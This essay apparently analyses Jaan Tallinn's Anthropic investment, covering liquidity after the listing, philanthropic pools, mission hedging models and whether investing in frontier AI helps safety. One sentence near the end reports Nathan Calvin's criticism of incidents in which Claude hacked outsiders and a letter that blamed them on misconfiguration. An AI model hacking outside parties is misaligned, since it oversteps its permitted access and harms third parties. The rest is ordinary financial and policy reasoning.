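For most of that time there was no open market for the shares. Private companies normally control who may buy their shares, and the sales they organise are often small and meant for staff. In 2025, for example, Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares held by anyone who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. A large outside holder would have had to find a buyer and get the company to agree to the sale.

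Selling in early 2024 would also have cost Tallinn about $15 billion in later gains, though he would have had the money three years sooner. Anthropic's Series D price was then about $30, equivalent to $3 for each of today's shares, so his 188 million shares would have brought in about $564 million, roughly 11 times what he gave that year. Whether selling then would have been a mistake depends on how much time is left to spend the money. A slow sale weakens the shares as a hedge for the same reason.

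The lock-up now adds between six months and a year. *A glossary to help understand what happens in an initial public offering*, an Associated Press guide carried by Boston 25 News, says that holders of nearly all of Anthropic's stock agreed to wait 180 days, while the co-founders and certain other shareholders agreed to 365. Financial Express says the longer period can apply to shareholders who own more than 0.5% of the fully diluted shares, although they may sell some earlier. If Forbes is right, Tallinn owns about twice that much, so he is probably in this group.

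The founders' exact early-release terms are public. They may transfer up to 29% of their shares from the 180th day after the prospectus, or from the second full trading day after the results for the first quarter of 2027 if that is sooner. They can sell the rest after the third-quarter results or on the 365th day, whichever comes first. If Tallinn has the same terms, he could sell shares worth about $4.5 billion at the listing price by mid-May 2027.

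Other shareholders can sell before then. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. By the time the first-quarter results for 2027 come out, up to 5.7 billion shares could have become available, almost six times the 980 million sold in the listing. Many holders will keep their shares, but Michael Kramer, a market strategist quoted in Financial Express, points to the chip company Cerebras, whose shares fell in September 2026 as its own shareholders became free to sell. The price could be much lower by the time Tallinn can sell.

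Tax affects both how much money is available and when. An American who sells Series A shares owes tax on a gain that makes up more than 99% of the sale price. Donating the shares to a charity generally avoids that tax, so the usual advice is to donate first and let the charity sell. Tallinn is Estonian and invests through a company, so the American rules are a poor guide to what he will owe.

Donated money can also go unspent for years. Many donors use a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them the tax deduction immediately and lets them choose the recipients later. *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists* (Allardice and Goldberg, 2026) reports that such funds hold over $300 billion in the United States and pay out only about a quarter of it each year, partly to other donor-advised funds. US law sets no minimum payout for these funds, though it requires private foundations to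 distribute at least 5% a year.

With no investment growth, an account that pays out a quarter of its balance each year takes about two and a half years to spend half its money. A foundation that pays out 5% a year takes more than 13 years, and if its investments grow by 5% a year, its balance never falls by half. Allardice and Goldberg run GiveDirectly and Founders Pledge, which would gain from faster giving, but their argument for it matters especially to donors who think the decisive years for AI are close.

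### What happened to the other early stakes?

FTX's stake was more than twice the size of Tallinn's. Its $500 million bought about 44.5 million shares at the Series B price, or 445 million in today's terms. Those shares would have been worth about $37 billion at the listing price.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its estate sold the shares in 2024 to repay creditors. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that institutional buyers paid $884 million for the whole holding, roughly 8% of Anthropic. That looks too low, because at the Series D price of $30 a share, the holding would have sold for about $1.34 billion, and $884 million would have bought only two thirds of it. The most likely explanation is that $884 million was the first of at least two sales.

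In either case the creditors got the money. Sam Bankman-Fried, who received a 25-year sentence for fraud, had been a leading funder of effective altruism, so people in that movement might reasonably have expected some of the gain to go to safety work.

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, by contrast, made their gift binding before the listing. A spokesperson told the New York Times that the couple had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit, according to an Associated Press report on KSL. They have not named the nonprofit. Once a charity owns shares, the donors cannot take them back or lose them to their own debts. Giving up the stake also gives the couple some distance from Anthropic when they talk about it.

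The transfer commits the money to charity, though not necessarily to AI safety. Since 2014, Moskovitz and Tuna's main funding organisation, Coefficient Giving, has directed more than $8 billion to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and effective altruism. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which mostly supports global health charities, to $1 billion.

The Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation also bought Anthropic shares, as leaders of the first two announced in Observer's *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I.* (2024). Their gains can pay for more grants without any new promise from a donor. But they described their purpose as earning a financial return and benefiting society, and their examples of AI work concerned things like facial recognition, deepfakes and technology for disabled people, little of which is safety work in the sense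 of preventing a catastrophe.

Even among investors who picked the right company, the result for safety work varied greatly. Creditors received the proceeds from about 70% of the shares held by Tallinn and FTX combined.

This is one reason not to judge the strategy by Tallinn's 260-fold gain. Another is that he is famous as an investor because Anthropic succeeded. His stake in DeepMind was worth perhaps $4 million when Google bought the company, which may have been an excellent return but would have covered less than a tenth of his 2024 grants. Nobody seems to keep a list of AI investments that safety-minded people lost money on, and newspapers rarely profile investors whose shares became worthless.

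A defender of the strategy could argue that early-stage investing always works like this. One investment that returns 260 times the money invested covers 259 others of the same size that lose everything. Someone who thought in 2021 that Anthropic had a 1% chance of such a return, and would otherwise fail completely, should have expected 2.6 times their money back. That is a fair defence of Tallinn's decision, but it also means his actual return was about a hundred times what such an investor would have expected.

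People who copy him now cannot get the same return. For shares bought at $83 to rise 260-fold, Anthropic would have to be worth about $390 trillion, roughly three times what the world produces in a year. Even a tenfold gain would require a value of $15 trillion. New investors would have to justify the strategy with much smaller returns, although buying listed shares also helps the company much less.

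### How much other AI money is coming?

The safety field may soon have many other potential donors who got rich from AI. The main pools of money differ in who controls them and in what the owners have promised:

| Pool | Approximate value | Who controls it now | Is it for AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn's Anthropic stake | $15.6 billion | Tallinn | He says so, but has published no plan |
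| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion | The founders | They have not limited it to safety |
| Anthropic employees' pledges | $20 billion | The employees, until they donate | Each employee chooses |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | $46 billion | Anthropic, which has reserved the shares | Follows the employees' choices |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | A company that Anthropic owns | Its first commitment concerns jobs |
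| OpenAI Foundation | $180 billion | A nonprofit | Only partly |

The Anthropic values use the listing price of $83 a share. The amounts in news reports differ mainly because reporters counted different things. KSL's Associated Press report gives $112 billion for the founders' pledge alone. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays a TechCrunch estimate that leaves out the founders. That estimate covers the Public Benefit Fund ($80 billion), employee pledges ($23 billion) and Anthropic's matching gifts ($53 billion). TechCrunch valued the fund at about $95 a share, so its amounts are higher than those in the table. Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent* gave $48 billion for the same fund in October because it used the valuation from May.

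At $83 a share, the four Anthropic pools are worth about $250 billion, or about a sixth of the company's fully diluted value. Anthropic puts the portion of its shares for public purposes slightly higher, at roughly 20%.

The founders' pledge is the largest of the four and the least secure. The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, but no report describes a contract or a deadline. Many billionaires have made a similar promise, the Giving Pledge, since 2010, and Allardice and Goldberg call the follow-through "underwhelming". The founders also have interests beyond AI safety. According to the US Treasury secretary, at least one of them will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

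Anthropic has made a firmer commitment to match employee gifts. It matches them three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff, and has set aside more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September 2026. About half of its employees take part, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The match still depends on employees making the gifts they pledged, and many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

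These gifts are probably the most likely source of new safety money. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that much of the money would go to AI safety research and groups linked to effective altruism. If a tenth of the employee gifts and the match went to safety, that would be over $6 billion, about 40% of the value of Tallinn's stake.

The Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*. Anthropic promised the fund 5% of its shares, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. Anthropic has said the fund will not pay for lobbying or political giving, but might support nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. It had not yet published the fund's governing rules when it announced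 the fund in October. The first $200 million is for studying AI's effects on workers.

The OpenAI Foundation's money is legally tied to a nonprofit's purposes, which makes it safer than a personal pledge. An essay in the newsletter The Counterfactual puts the foundation's equity in OpenAI at $180 billion. OpenAI said in October 2025 that the foundation would start by committing $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI, which overlaps with safety work but is much broader.

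Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that the valuations of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy, which may not all become grants. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe."

### Can the safety field use this much money?

To spend $15.6 billion over five years, Tallinn would have to give away about $3.1 billion a year, around 60 times what he gave in 2024. At his 2024 rate, the money would last about 300 years.

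The Counterfactual estimates that a few thousand people work on risks from AI, and that the field has between 30 and 60 grantmakers, who find projects, judge them and decide what to fund. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team gave out $140 million in a year with three grantmakers, or about $47 million each. At that rate, giving away Tallinn's $3.1 billion a year would take about 66 grantmakers, more than even the higher estimate for the whole field. Anthropic's founders and employees will be looking for the same people.

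This bottleneck may be easier to fix than it looks. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, wrote that his team had roughly tripled its staff and its grants in a year, and he thought each dollar was doing about as much good as before. If that is right, good projects were waiting for someone to assess them. But tripling a small team is not strong evidence about a 60-fold increase, and he was judging his own team's work.

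Money can also attract people from AI companies. The Counterfactual puts most senior machine learning researchers' pay at those companies at $500,000 to $1 million. Hiring a thousand of them at the top of that range would cost $1 billion a year, which Tallinn could pay for about 15 years. But a thousand suitable researchers might not leave, and there may not be enough experienced people to lead them.

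An extra dollar will probably still buy less than it did in 2021. A common rule of thumb is that each doubling of a field's funding does about the same amount of good. By that rule, an extra dollar does a tenth as much good when total funding is ten times larger. But money that grew 260-fold would still do more good than the original donation unless the field's total funding grew at least as much.

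That comparison is too generous to Tallinn because it treats his money as a small addition. If other donors spend $1 billion a year on safety and he adds $3.1 billion, then under the same rule his money would do a little under half as much good as it would if every dollar were as useful as his first. The comparison also leaves out the later effects of early grants. A grant in 2021 could have trained people who would now be running organisations and deciding how to spend the new money. Neither point alone cancels out a 260-fold gain, but they would matter a lot to an investor who only tripled their money.

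The essay in The Counterfactual accepts that research cannot absorb billions soon and argues for spending them on politics and the media, where companies already know how to use large budgets. A major film costs $200 million to $300 million to make and market, and Barack Obama's 2012 campaign spent $1.1 billion. Large budgets do not guarantee that voters will care, but the essay does show how little safety groups now spend in this area. By its figures, the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the CAIS Action Fund, a group that lobbies for AI safety, spent $310,000.

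Tallinn's money could be especially useful for political work, because Anthropic has ruled out lobbying by its Public Benefit Fund and American charities face legal limits on such work. US law generally bars foreigners like him from paying for election campaigns, but he could fund policy research and public campaigns about AI. Matching a year of the industry's federal lobbying budget would take less than 1% of his stake.

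## Does the money arrive in the futures where it is most needed?

Tallinn's third premise was that the world needs his giving more if AI moves faster. If he is right, Anthropic shares have an advantage besides their average return, because they should be worth most in futures where AI progress is fast, which is when he most wants money to give. Holding assets that pay most when a donor's cause most needs money is called mission hedging.

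The economist Brigitte Roth Tran set out the idea in a 2015 draft of *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*. In one of her examples, a foundation that fights lung cancer owns tobacco shares. If smoking increases, the shares probably rise, so the foundation has more money when it has more work to do. If smoking declines, the shares probably fall, but the foundation also needs less money. Hauke Hillebrandt's *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* (2018) applied this to AI, suggesting that people worried about the technology might buy shares in the companies developing it and donate the profits.

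### How does the hedge work?

Let *R* be what a dollar invested today is worth when the donor spends it, and let *v* be the good that a dollar does at that point. The expected good from each dollar invested is:

E[*R* × *v*] = E[*R*] × E[*v*] + Cov(*R*, *v*)

E is the average over possible futures, weighted by likelihood. Cov, the covariance, is positive if *R* tends to be high when *v* is high. A donor who compares investments only by their average return ignores the covariance.

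Suppose that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that a dollar of safety work does three times as much good in the fast future:

| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good done per dollar spent | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Value of $1 put into an AI stake | $10 | $0.50 | $5.25 |
| Value of $1 put into an index fund | $5.25 | $5.25 | $5.25 |
| Good done by the AI stake | 30 | 0.5 | 15.25 |
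| Good done by the index fund | 15.75 | 5.25 | 10.5 |

No index fund reliably returns 5.25 times the money, but the example gives both investments the same average return so that they differ only in which futures they pay off in. Multiplying the averages gives 10.5 units of good for both, and the covariance accounts for the other 4.75 units from the AI stake.

A hedge can be worth holding even if it earns less on average. In Hillebrandt's climate example, a $1 million holding of fossil fuel shares earns $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe, while a diversified portfolio earns $50,000 either way. He assumes that $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life under mild warming and 100 under severe warming. If both are equally likely, the fossil fuel shares earn 30% less on average but buy an average of 3,050 healthy years instead of 2,750.

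Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, derives a similar formula from a fuller model. A foundation invests its endowment, and then a shock changes both the level of the harmful activity and the value of the foundation's shares. The foundation spends all its remaining money on reducing the activity. Roth Tran calculates the foundation's gain from moving a little money from one asset to another. Part of the gain comes from the difference in expected returns, and the rest from how closely the difference in actual returns follows the value of an extra dollar to the foundation. The foundation may want to keep some of the company-specific risk that ordinary investors try to diversify away, if the company does well when the problem gets worse.

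She told the American Economic Association (2019) that this was "a specific strategy for specific foundations". It suits a donor with one main cause, like Tallinn, better than one who might switch causes. Hillebrandt warned that it works only if the investment does not itself enable much harm. He thought this was safe to assume for listed shares but not for seed funding of a harmful start-up. Tallinn's 2021 investment was closer to seed funding.

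### What if the donor cannot sell in time?

The example assumes that the donor can sell the whole AI stake while the money is still useful. If they can sell only 20% of it in time in the fast future, each dollar invested provides $2 instead of $10, and that $2 does 6 units of good. Averaging this with the 0.5 units from the slow future gives 3.25 units, less than a third of what the index fund yields.

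The stake still pays more when the need is greater, so the covariance is positive. But the average amount the donor can spend has dropped from $5.25 to $1.25. To match the index fund, the donor would have to sell about 68% of the stake in time.

A more urgent need lowers that threshold only slightly. No matter how valuable money becomes in the fast future, the donor still has to be able to sell more than 52.5% of the stake, because the index fund also provides $5.25 in that future.

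Tallinn accepts that this is a problem. In the 2025 discussion, someone asked whether he had taken any profits out of Anthropic or expected to before "the singularity/doom". He replied that illiquidity was a big constraint on his philanthropy, and that his policy "does not work too well" if powerful AI arrives very soon.

Anthropic's listing has made the problem smaller. If Tallinn has the same lock-up terms as the founders, he can sell at most 29% of his shares before autumn 2027, well under the 68% in the example. If the decisive period for AI comes before then, the lock-up could make the hedge fail. If it comes in the 2030s, he will have had years to sell, and the field's ability to spend the money well will matter more.

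### Does a dollar do more good when AI moves fast?

With no limits on selling, the AI stake in the example beats the index fund if a dollar does more good in the fast future than in the slow one, and loses if it does less. For example, if the 3 in the table were 0.5, the stake would yield 2.75 units and the fund about 3.9.

A participant in the online discussion *Mission-correlated investing* called this "the key bet" behind an AI portfolio that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had publicly mentioned considering.

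Roth Tran describes two situations in which money does more good as a problem grows. In the first, the damage accelerates, as when a species loses the last of its habitat. In the second, the remedy removes a fixed percentage of the problem. For example, an advertising campaign that persuades 1% of smokers to quit helps more people when more people smoke. AI safety does not clearly fit either situation. A research result does not remove a fixed percentage of the danger, and it may apply to only one kind of AI system.

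Michael Dickens' *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* (2022) has an argument that fits research better. He compares research to drawing ideas from an urn, where any idea might be the one that makes AI safe. Each draw matters more if powerful AI is close, because fewer draws are left. If it is decades away, somebody else will probably draw the same idea later anyway.

But Dickens also thought safety work might succeed only if researchers do enough in time, with no benefit from falling short. Fast progress could then make success so unlikely that an extra dollar would do more good in a slow future. A donor who believes this should want an asset that pays most when AI progress is slow, which is the opposite of a hedge. In *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* (2022), Dickens calls this mission leveraging.

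Hillebrandt suggested that the value of money might rise and then fall as a problem gets worse, which seems the most plausible pattern for AI. When progress is fairly fast, researchers have more capable systems to study and politicians have more reason to listen. When it is extremely fast, there may be only months to hire people and run experiments. After a catastrophe, money may buy nothing, which Hillebrandt summed up with the saying "You cannot short the apocalypse". Money could also lose most of its value in a good future, if AI made everyone rich.

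What other donors own also matters. Dickens recommends that donors look at the combined portfolio of everyone who shares their goals, because an extra dollar does less good when those other donors are also rich. Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged shares that will be worth most in the same futures as Tallinn's.

In the extreme case, the AI stake from the example supplies all funding for safety work, so the field has 20 times as much money in the fast future as in the slow one. If each doubling of funding does about the same amount of good, an extra dollar does 0.3 units of good in the fast future and 2 in the slow one. A new donor would do about 6 units of good per dollar with the index fund and only 2 with the AI stake. The case for hedging was therefore stronger for Tallinn in 2021 than it is for someone who copies him now.

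### Do AI shares rise when AI moves fast?

Dickens tried to measure how closely share prices follow technical progress. AI companies had too short a history, so he began with other industries. Between 1973 and 2013, the correlation between an industry's revenue growth and its share returns averaged 0.21, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. After he removed market-wide movements, it fell to 0.04.

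He then compared AI progress with chip makers' shares and with the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, using data from 2008 to 2021 at most:

| Measure of AI progress | Correlation with chip shares | Correlation with the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI tests | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Progress implied by computing power used in training | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Progress implied by model size | 0.52 | 0.50 |

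By two of these measures, chip shares were hardly a better hedge than an ordinary index fund. Dickens guessed that even a carefully chosen hedge would not get much above 0.5.

These figures are weak evidence about today because they come from a few annual data points from before ChatGPT, when AI accounted for much less of the chip industry's sales. Dickens himself called the correlations unstable. Anthropic's value probably depends more on AI progress than a chip maker's did in 2015.

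But a single AI company can do badly while the field speeds up. Rivals may cut prices or overtake it, or a government may restrict what the company can sell. A commenter on Hillebrandt's post suggested that a scandal could embarrass AI developers and also be a warning of worse to come. Their shares would then fall just as the need for safety work became obvious. Hillebrandt replied that scandals would have little effect unless they changed the industry's ability to build better AI. He advised spreading the money over several companies, whereas Tallinn's stake is in one.

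Suppose the AI stake in the example grows tenfold in only some of the fast futures and falls by half in the others. To match the index fund, it would have to grow tenfold in two thirds of the fast futures.

### Are listed shares a better hedge than private ones?

AI shares fell sharply in July 2026 without a comparable slowdown in AI. The technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 lost about 10% that month. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness unwinds hedge fund with up to $24B* reports that Micron, SanDisk, CoreWeave and Nebius, which supply memory chips or computing power, each fell by more than 35%. According to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, companies were still building data centres, but investors had begun to doubt that the spending would pay off.

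The fall nearly destroyed Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fund is a useful comparison for charities because it held both listed AI shares and a private stake in Anthropic. It had borrowed roughly $3 for every dollar of its own, according to 赵's *“AI股神”崩盘记*, which retells a Wall Street Journal account. When prices fell, its banks demanded more collateral. On 29 July the fund was looking for someone to buy its Anthropic stake overnight. The next day it sold most of its listed shares to Citadel, a larger investment firm, shortly before some of them recovered.

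The fund kept its Anthropic stake, which it had bought in the Series H round in May. By November the listing price was about 41% above what it had paid. The fund may have avoided a bad sale because private shares are hard to sell. But a safety group that needed to pay its staff that week would have been in trouble.

The fund had gained 439% by the end of June, then lost 65% in the third quarter. BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss* (2026) reports that it was still up 88.5% for the year to September. An investor with the same shares and no debt could have waited for prices to recover.

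Donors can turn listed shares into grants at short notice more easily than private stakes. A private stake in a frontier company may follow AI progress more closely and rise much further, but its owner may have to wait years to use the gains. Anthropic shares now have some of both advantages, at least for holders who are free to sell.

In *Quick thoughts on investing for transformative AI (TAI)*, Dickens also considers call options on a broad index, which give the right to buy the index at a fixed price. They pay well if the whole market rises sharply, and the donor doesn't have to guess which company will win. But he expects such a boom only shortly before AI transforms the economy, which would leave little time to spend the money.

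### What would a crash do to safety funding?

If AI shares crashed because progress had slowed, the hedge would be working as intended, because donors would have less money but the field would have more time. If they crashed because of high interest rates or investors' doubts, as in July 2026, donors would lose the money while the danger stayed much the same.

Other assets would probably not make up the loss. Cryptocurrency, which has paid for some of Tallinn's giving, often falls along with technology shares. Safety groups might also find it harder to replace lost donations, because many people would take a crash as a sign that warnings about powerful AI had been exaggerated.

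Tallinn could keep giving through a large fall in Anthropic's value, since even half his stake would far exceed his yearly grants. Groups that had hired staff because they expected much larger donations would be more exposed. Donors could protect them by selling some shares early and keeping a few years of promised grants in cash or government bonds. That would weaken the hedge slightly, but it would make money available immediately if AI progress suddenly sped up.

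### How much is the hedge worth?

Dickens concluded that mission hedging does help in theory, but usually by too little to be a priority. In his general model, the best share of a donor's wealth to put into a hedge is:

*ρ* × *σ*ₚ / (*γ* × *σ*ₕ)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the hedge and the problem, *σ*ₚ is how much the problem varies from year to year, *σ*ₕ is how much the hedge's returns vary, and *γ* is the donor's aversion to risk. Dickens estimated that AI progress varies by about 14% a year and assumed 18% for the hedge. With those figures and a risk aversion of 2, the formula gives a hedge of about 8% of the donor's wealth at a correlation of 0.2, and about 19% at 0.5. Across the inputs he tried for causes in general, hedging raised expected utility, his measure of the good done, by 0.01% to 0.3%.

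Dickens finds a much smaller benefit than in the two-future example because his assumptions are much milder. In the example, a dollar's value triples and the shares follow AI progress perfectly. Dickens assumes that a dollar's value rises in proportion to AI progress, so a year of unusually fast progress might make it 14% more valuable. For shares whose returns vary by 30% a year, the covariance is then worth less than one percentage point of extra annual return at a correlation of 0.2, and only about two points at a correlation of 0.5.

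A donor can often gain more by diversifying. Dickens preferred a broad portfolio bought partly with borrowed money, and expected it to earn more than a hedge of similar risk. If the portfolio earned five percentage points more a year, the hedge would have to beat its own average return by five points in a future where AI moves fast to match it. He thought there was a 70% chance that AI safety donors should not move more money into hedging.

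His alternative is also risky. By his figures, a diversified portfolio with that much borrowing would have lost about 85% in the Great Depression, and lenders might have forced a sale long before the recovery. He accepted that hedging looks better for donors who cannot borrow, and that AI shares look better if they are likely to beat the market. But he counted beating the market as ordinary profit-seeking, which accounts for most of Tallinn's gain from Anthropic.

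The model's biggest weakness is its assumption about what a dollar achieves, which Dickens admitted he had "basically made up". Because the model is built on ordinary yearly variation, it may also miss a sudden leap in AI, the event Tallinn is worried about. In his later note, Dickens guessed that there was perhaps a 25% chance that investing for such a leap would work, meaning that share prices would rise early enough for donors to spend the gains usefully.

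Few of these doubts are reasons to keep almost everything in one company. In Dickens' model, a large existing holding is a separate case, and the first money from selling it should usually go into a diversified portfolio. For Tallinn, whose fortune is now mostly Anthropic shares, a hedge of 8% to 19% would be roughly $1.2 billion to $3 billion of his $15.6 billion stake. Anthropic's share price probably varies by much more than 18% a year, which would make the right hedge even smaller.

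## When would the safety spending outweigh the harm of investing?

An investor who fears AI has to weigh the good that the extra safety money does against the harm that the extra company money does. For each dollar invested, buying shares in a frontier AI company beats an ordinary investment if:

*g*(*R* − *R*₀)*s* > *ah* + *e*

- *R* is how many dollars each dollar in the company turns into, and *R*₀ is the same figure for an ordinary investment, such as an index fund.
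- *g* is the share of the gains that the investor spends on safety work while it can still help.
- *s* is the good that a dollar of safety work does.
- *a* is additionality, the part that is extra money for the company.
- *h* is the harm done by each extra dollar that reaches the company.
- *e* is the cost, per dollar invested, of seeming to endorse the company and of keeping quiet about its faults.

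The figures below set *e* to zero. This favours investing because it leaves out endorsement and silence, which were among Wei Dai's main reasons for turning Anthropic down. The investment then passes if *h*/*s* is below *g*(*R* − *R*₀)/*a*.

Suppose the AI shares are expected to return 5 times the money, an ordinary investment returns 2.5 times, the investor spends half the gains in time, and additionality is 10%. The break-even ratio is then 0.5 × (5 − 2.5) / 0.1, or 12.5, so the safety spending outweighs the harm unless an extra dollar for the company does more than 12.5 times as much harm as a safety dollar does good. For the $60 million that Forbes estimates Tallinn invested, these inputs mean $75 million more for safety work and $6 million more for Anthropic.

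| Multiple on the AI shares | Additionality | Break-even ratio of *h* to *s* |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 10% | 12.5 |
| 5 | 100% | 1.25 |
| 260 (Tallinn's actual return) | 10% | about 1,290 |

All the inputs except the 260 are illustrative. The 2.5 is fairly high for an ordinary investment, because an investor would need to earn about 18% a year to reach it between May 2021 and the listing. The 10% may understate the harm of Tallinn's investment, since it counts only money that reaches Anthropic. Investors he displaced may have invested in a second frontier company and displaced others there, and so on. If additionality was 10% at every company, and 90% of the displaced money stayed in the field at each step, frontier companies together would gain about 53 cents per dollar he invested, and the 12.5 would fall to about 2.4.

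The formula also uses the same *g* for both investments, although index funds are much easier to sell. If the investor could spend 90% of the index fund in time but only half of the AI stake, the 12.5 would fall to 2.5.

Investors could instead have donated the money in 2021. If an investment grows fivefold and half the proceeds are spent in time, each dollar invested provides $2.50 for safety work later. Donating in 2021 would have been better if a dollar did more than 2.5 times as much good then as it does now, even if the investment did no harm.

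### Which return should count?

With the 260-fold return, the strategy passes unless the harm per dollar is enormous. But Tallinn had to decide in 2021, when he could not know that Anthropic would succeed. Judging investments by their actual returns would justify almost any reckless one that happened to pay off, and would leave out everyone who followed the same rule and lost their money.

The expected return is very sensitive to the estimated chance of an unlikely success, and nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance for a company with no product. At the 1% chance of a 260-fold return considered earlier, the expected multiple is 2.6 and the break-even ratio is only 0.5. At a 2% chance, the multiple is 5.2 and the ratio is 13.5.

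People familiar with Tallinn's investment in Anthropic told CNBC that he did not expect the venture to become profitable, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. If his expected multiple was below that of an ordinary investment, the left side of the test was negative, and the investment could pass only if money for Anthropic did good in itself. That fits the reasons he gave in his early interviews. CzechCrunch reports that he also told Äripäev he tries to invest in AI companies simply to be there and talk to people.

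The CNBC account comes from unnamed people, and it is compatible with a high expected return. An investor can think a start-up will probably fail and still invest because the return would be very large if it succeeded.

Additionality and expected return also tend to rise together. If many investors had wanted to take Tallinn's place, they would normally have bid up the price until the shares offered only an ordinary return. If the shares were cheap because others doubted Anthropic, few people would have replaced him. The break-even ratio is 2.5 for a popular round with 10% additionality and a multiple of 3, and 8.75 for an unpopular round with 100% additionality and a multiple of 20. The investment that helps the company more can therefore still be the better one.

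This link might not apply to Tallinn if the founders sold shares to people they trusted for less than venture firms would have paid. His remark that Anthropic might have got a better valuation elsewhere suggests he believes something like this happened, but Midha's account of 21 refusals suggests it did not.

### Could more money for Anthropic make AI safer?

The harm *h* could be negative, meaning that an extra dollar for Anthropic reduces the danger. An investor should then want high additionality, and could justify buying the shares even at a loss. Tallinn's claim that others would have funded Anthropic anyway would count against the investment, because it would mean he deserved little credit.

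Anthropic's case for a negative *h* is what Dario Amodei calls the "race to the top", in which a frontier company shows that careful development can make money, and rivals then copy its precautions to keep customers, staff and the goodwill of governments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to a critic in which Amodei says this works far better when the careful company is at the frontier.

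Being at the frontier also puts pressure on rivals to move faster. Suppose that without Anthropic, whichever company first builds very powerful AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic then joins the race, with a 40% chance of getting there first and, because it is more careful, only a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The overall risk falls to 18%. But if the extra competition makes every company cut corners and raises each one's risk by more than a ninth, Anthropic's entry will have pushed the overall risk above 20%, even though it is the safest company.

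If rivals copy enough of Anthropic's precautions to cut their own risk from 20% to 18%, the overall risk falls to 16.8%. Competition could then raise everyone's risk by up to 19% before Anthropic did net harm. These numbers are invented, but they show that judging Anthropic's net effect requires knowing how rivals respond to it, as well as how its conduct compares with OpenAI's.

Other AI companies have sometimes followed Anthropic's lead on safety. In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out what precautions increasingly capable models would need. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year. Governments and outside researchers were asking all three companies for such policies at the time, so Anthropic can claim only part of the credit.

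Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out that November and set off the AI boom. If Anthropic had released Claude first, the boom might have started months earlier, and Tallinn's money would have helped pay for it.

Some people worried about AI think even Anthropic's later progress was useful. One safety researcher wrote in an online discussion that it was probably good that Anthropic had pushed the frontier, but that its leaders had been either dishonest or careless in predicting whether they would.

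### What has Anthropic done since 2025?

Amodei's reply lists actions Anthropic took over the past year that he says cost it money and made AI safer. The company supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and he says it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed its Mythos model, clashed with the US Department of War, supported limits on chip exports and refused to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive and does not think they were a scheme, though he believes other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

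Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had pointed to Anthropic's deals for about $500 billion of computing power, a team designing its own chips, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Calvin also objected to a draft bill Anthropic gave Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law, and to a letter that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. Amodei said the spending was ordinary business and predated his call for the industry to pace itself. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill and the letter better.

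The most important item on Calvin's list is probably the February 2026 change to the Responsible Scaling Policy. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development on its own if it lacked adequate safety measures. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. According to *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the company argues that if it paused alone, it would fall behind other developers while doing little to reduce the overall risk.

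The newsletter replies that looser commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them further. This is the reverse of the race to the top. Anthropic's argument for the change also weakens its case for a negative *h*. If rivals would have kept developing while Anthropic paused, they were not copying its most demanding precaution.

Anthropic's plans have become harder to reconcile with the cautious company that investors thought they were funding. Its prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps build the next, and Claude made more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to Mint. The company also plans investments that it says "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance" (Collins, 2026, *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*).

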